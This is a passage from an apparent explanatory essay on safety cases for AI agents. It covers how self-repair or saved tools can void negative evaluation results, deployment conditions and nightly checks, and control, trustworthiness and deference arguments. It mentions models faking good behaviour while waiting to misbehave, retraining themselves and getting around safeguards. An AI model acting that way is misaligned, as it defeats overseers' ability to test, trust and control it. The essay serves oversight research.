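No fixed margin can guarantee that a negative result will continue to hold, because nobody knows *r* in advance. It depends on what the agent lacks and on its repair budget. A repair test gives an estimate for the budgets that evaluators tried, but writing one tool can raise the success rate abruptly, so the estimate may not hold for other budgets. In the invented ten-step task, repairing both weak steps raised the success rate from 0.17% to 42%, a factor of 256. If the threshold had been a hundred times the agent's initial success rate, the repaired agent would still have crossed it.

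The size of the margin also depends on the scale used to measure it. The same repair might multiply the success rate on one attack by 256 but make the typical attack the agent can manage only 50% longer, so a developer could report either an enormous gain or a modest one. The scale that matters is the one closest to the harm, which evaluators often can't measure directly.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a fixed sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold. The company dropped the number a year later, explaining that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the buffer precisely. The 2024 policy instead called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. Such estimates can account for a model's ability to build tools, which a fixed multiple cannot, but they also give a company more room to reach the answer it wants.

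### Writing a claim that can expire

A developer can make a negative result more dependable by stating exactly what it covers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that its systems are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. One premise is that the systems will stay incapable of the test tasks even if they learn or people modify them during the deployment window, the period for which the developer seeks approval. To extend the window, the developer would need a new assessment, much as a nuclear operator must renew its licence.

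Suppose a developer lends a coding agent to a bank for five sessions in March and wants to claim that the agent can't take over the bank's network. Evaluators build a copy of the network and make 300 independent repair attempts, each with the same resources as a session at the bank. All fail. The developer can then be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1% per session, which makes the chance of a takeover in five sessions less than 5%. The table lists the conditions the developer has to attach to its claim.

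| Condition | What the developer states | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version whose digital fingerprint the evaluators recorded | Any further training, or a different model |
| Scaffold | Version 12, which the developer restores before every session | Any lasting change to the prompts, the code or the way the work is divided |
| Tools | A command line, a code search and a test runner | A new tool that survives from one session to the next |
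| Memory | Empty at the start of every session | Notes that carry over |
| Access | The bank's development servers, with no internet and no other models | A new connection, account or password |
| Budget | Eight hours and 20 million tokens per session | A session that exceeds either limit |
| Period | Five sessions, all in March | A sixth session, or 1 April |

When a condition fails, the developer loses its evidence that the agent is safe, even though the agent hasn't necessarily become dangerous. The developer must then either restore the condition or test again. If it finds a saved script after the second session, for instance, it can delete the script or run the evaluation with the script in place.

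The developer also has to show that the conditions hold. If each of the seven has a 99% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is about 93%. The 7% chance that at least one fails is larger than the 5% the developer calculated from the test. More repair attempts would reduce the 5%, but only better control of the agent's surroundings would reduce the 7%.

Such a claim is narrower than what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which says that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. If an agent is harmless only because the bank has cut off its internet access, they would call this a control argument. The bank can accept that argument for five sessions in March, but not as evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights.

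### What to watch between tests

The conditions suggest what a developer should look for while the model is in use. Five kinds of change deserve attention:

- **New tools kept across tasks.** A script that the agent writes and throws away affects one task. One that it saves and uses again may turn an earlier failure into a routine success. The developer can delete the agent's files after each task or require approval before the agent keeps one.
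- **Growth in memory.** Notes on past failures can help the agent avoid them. Their length is a poor guide to their effect, as the SkillsBench results showed. A better sign is a note that the agent opens shortly before it succeeds at something new.
- **Training jobs.** An agent that rents a processor and downloads an open model may be making a helper. Spending limits catch this only if they are low, because the PostTrainBench run that taught a small model to write Python functions cost at most about $35.
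- **Calls to other models.** The developer can allow only named models, in fixed versions.
- **Write access to the weights.** A deployed agent seldom needs this. If the developer removes it and checks the fingerprint of the weights regularly, it can rule out self-training.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors ask whether the scaffold is expanding itself, and acknowledge that this errs towards false alarms. A busy coding agent might save dozens of scripts in a day, nearly all of them harmless, and a company that ordered a full assessment for each would soon stop checking the scripts.

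The developer could triage the alarms with an inexpensive automatic test. Every night, for example, it could copy the agent with its tools and notes, give the copy 20 attempts at the ten-step task, and then delete the copy so that the deployed agent doesn't learn from the test. If the agent had repaired both weak steps, the copy would almost certainly succeed at least once, but if it had repaired only one, that night's test would miss the change more often than not.

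Twenty attempts without a success would therefore not extend the developer's claim, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. A single success would end the claim. A nightly test is useful for showing when a proper assessment is needed before the next scheduled date.

### Other ways to argue that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues describe three other kinds of argument a developer could use in a safety case once it can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm. They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in the order below as models become more powerful.

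**Control.** The developer accepts that the model could do harm if unrestricted, but argues that its safeguards would prevent this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such safeguards at every stage from research to public release. Acquired capabilities are a problem for control arguments too, because the developer has to show that users and models can't evade the safeguards, which is an inability argument about a different task. The developer can test this by having a red team (people who play the attacker) look for ways around the safeguards. But if the model later learns a technique that the red team didn't have, the result is out of date, just as a hacking test that the model failed is out of date once the model learns the missing skill.

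In a **trustworthiness** argument, the developer argues that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is the model's behaviour in many different situations, plus reasons to expect the same behaviour in use. A new skill doesn't automatically undermine this argument, which makes it attractive for models that keep improving.

Evidence that a model behaves well in tests also has weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues point out that a rare input may cause bad behaviour that testers never saw, and that conditions in use may differ from those in the test. A model might also fake good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave, and they think ruling this out will probably require fundamental advances in research. If a model retrains itself, evidence about the old weights may no longer apply to the new ones, as in Salib's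 example of a successor that learned to value something else.

**Deference** means relying on AI advisers to judge whether a system is safe, which may eventually be necessary if people can't judge complex systems themselves. The developer would need to show that the advisers judge safety at least as well as human decision-makers and consistently give their honest judgement. The second requirement means the developer must solve the problem of trustworthiness for the advisers before it can rely on deference. It would also have to make sure that an adviser and the model it assesses don't share the same fault, which is a real possibility if one company trained both on similar data.

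Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already combines several of these. On misalignment, it first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then gives evidence that severe misalignment is unlikely, and finally reasons to think that the company's protections would prevent much of the remaining harm. Claude also reviews the risk assessment in one section, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, so this is still far from deference.

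A combined argument is stronger than any of its parts if the parts fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the model can do the harmful thing after all, a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail, and a 10% chance that the model would try. If the three are independent, the overall risk is 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable limit.

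Self-repair can make these arguments fail together. A model that teaches itself to break into computers gains both a dangerous capability and a way around safeguards. If the safeguards then failed in half of cases instead of a tenth, the overall risk would be 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit. A developer that combines these arguments should therefore test first for any single new skill that would weaken more than one of them.

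### Did inability arguments fail on schedule?

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the forecast while models were catching up with human experts on tests that companies used as evidence of safety. On Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024, o1-preview scored 75% that September at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

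Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers would then switch from arguing that a model can't do dangerous things to arguing that it can't do them while people watch it closely. He thought the field was "not at all" ready for this.

The clearest case so far is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. The evidence was only a few days old. The announcement was enough to defeat an inability argument, because OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra was unable to do what the threshold describes, even though it had not yet shown that Astra could.

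By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, with stronger safeguards. In November it gave a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* notes that the company had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, one level lower, at High. The case for releasing these models now depends on who may use them and under what restrictions, much as Chan expected.

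The case of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, is less clear. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the model's system card that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. That figure is a lower bound, so it did not show that the acceleration was below the threshold of two. Even so, until 10 November Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic then removed that sentence and announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for later models. The inability argument for Opus 5.5 itself became weaker but did not clearly fail.

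Shlegeris was right about the direction. If we judge by the decision on Astra, his forecast was at least half a year early. But he didn't specify a capability or a level of danger, so any verdict on his timing depends on which ones a reader chooses. Some inability arguments are also still in use. Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff.

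Barnett and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that evaluations should not be the main assurance that an AI system is safe. Developers still use them heavily, though partly in a way that fits this view. OpenAI used evaluations to establish that Astra had a dangerous capability, rather than that it lacked one. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold.

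The disagreement concerns cases where a developer still gives weight to a model's failure on a test. Anthropic holds that an argument that a model won't commit sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", as long as the risk is merely plausible. Barnett and Thiergart would object that evaluators can't tell when that stage is over, since the model may have acquired the missing ability since the last test. Anthropic doesn't dispute this possibility in its August report, where the first limitation listed is that the models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".
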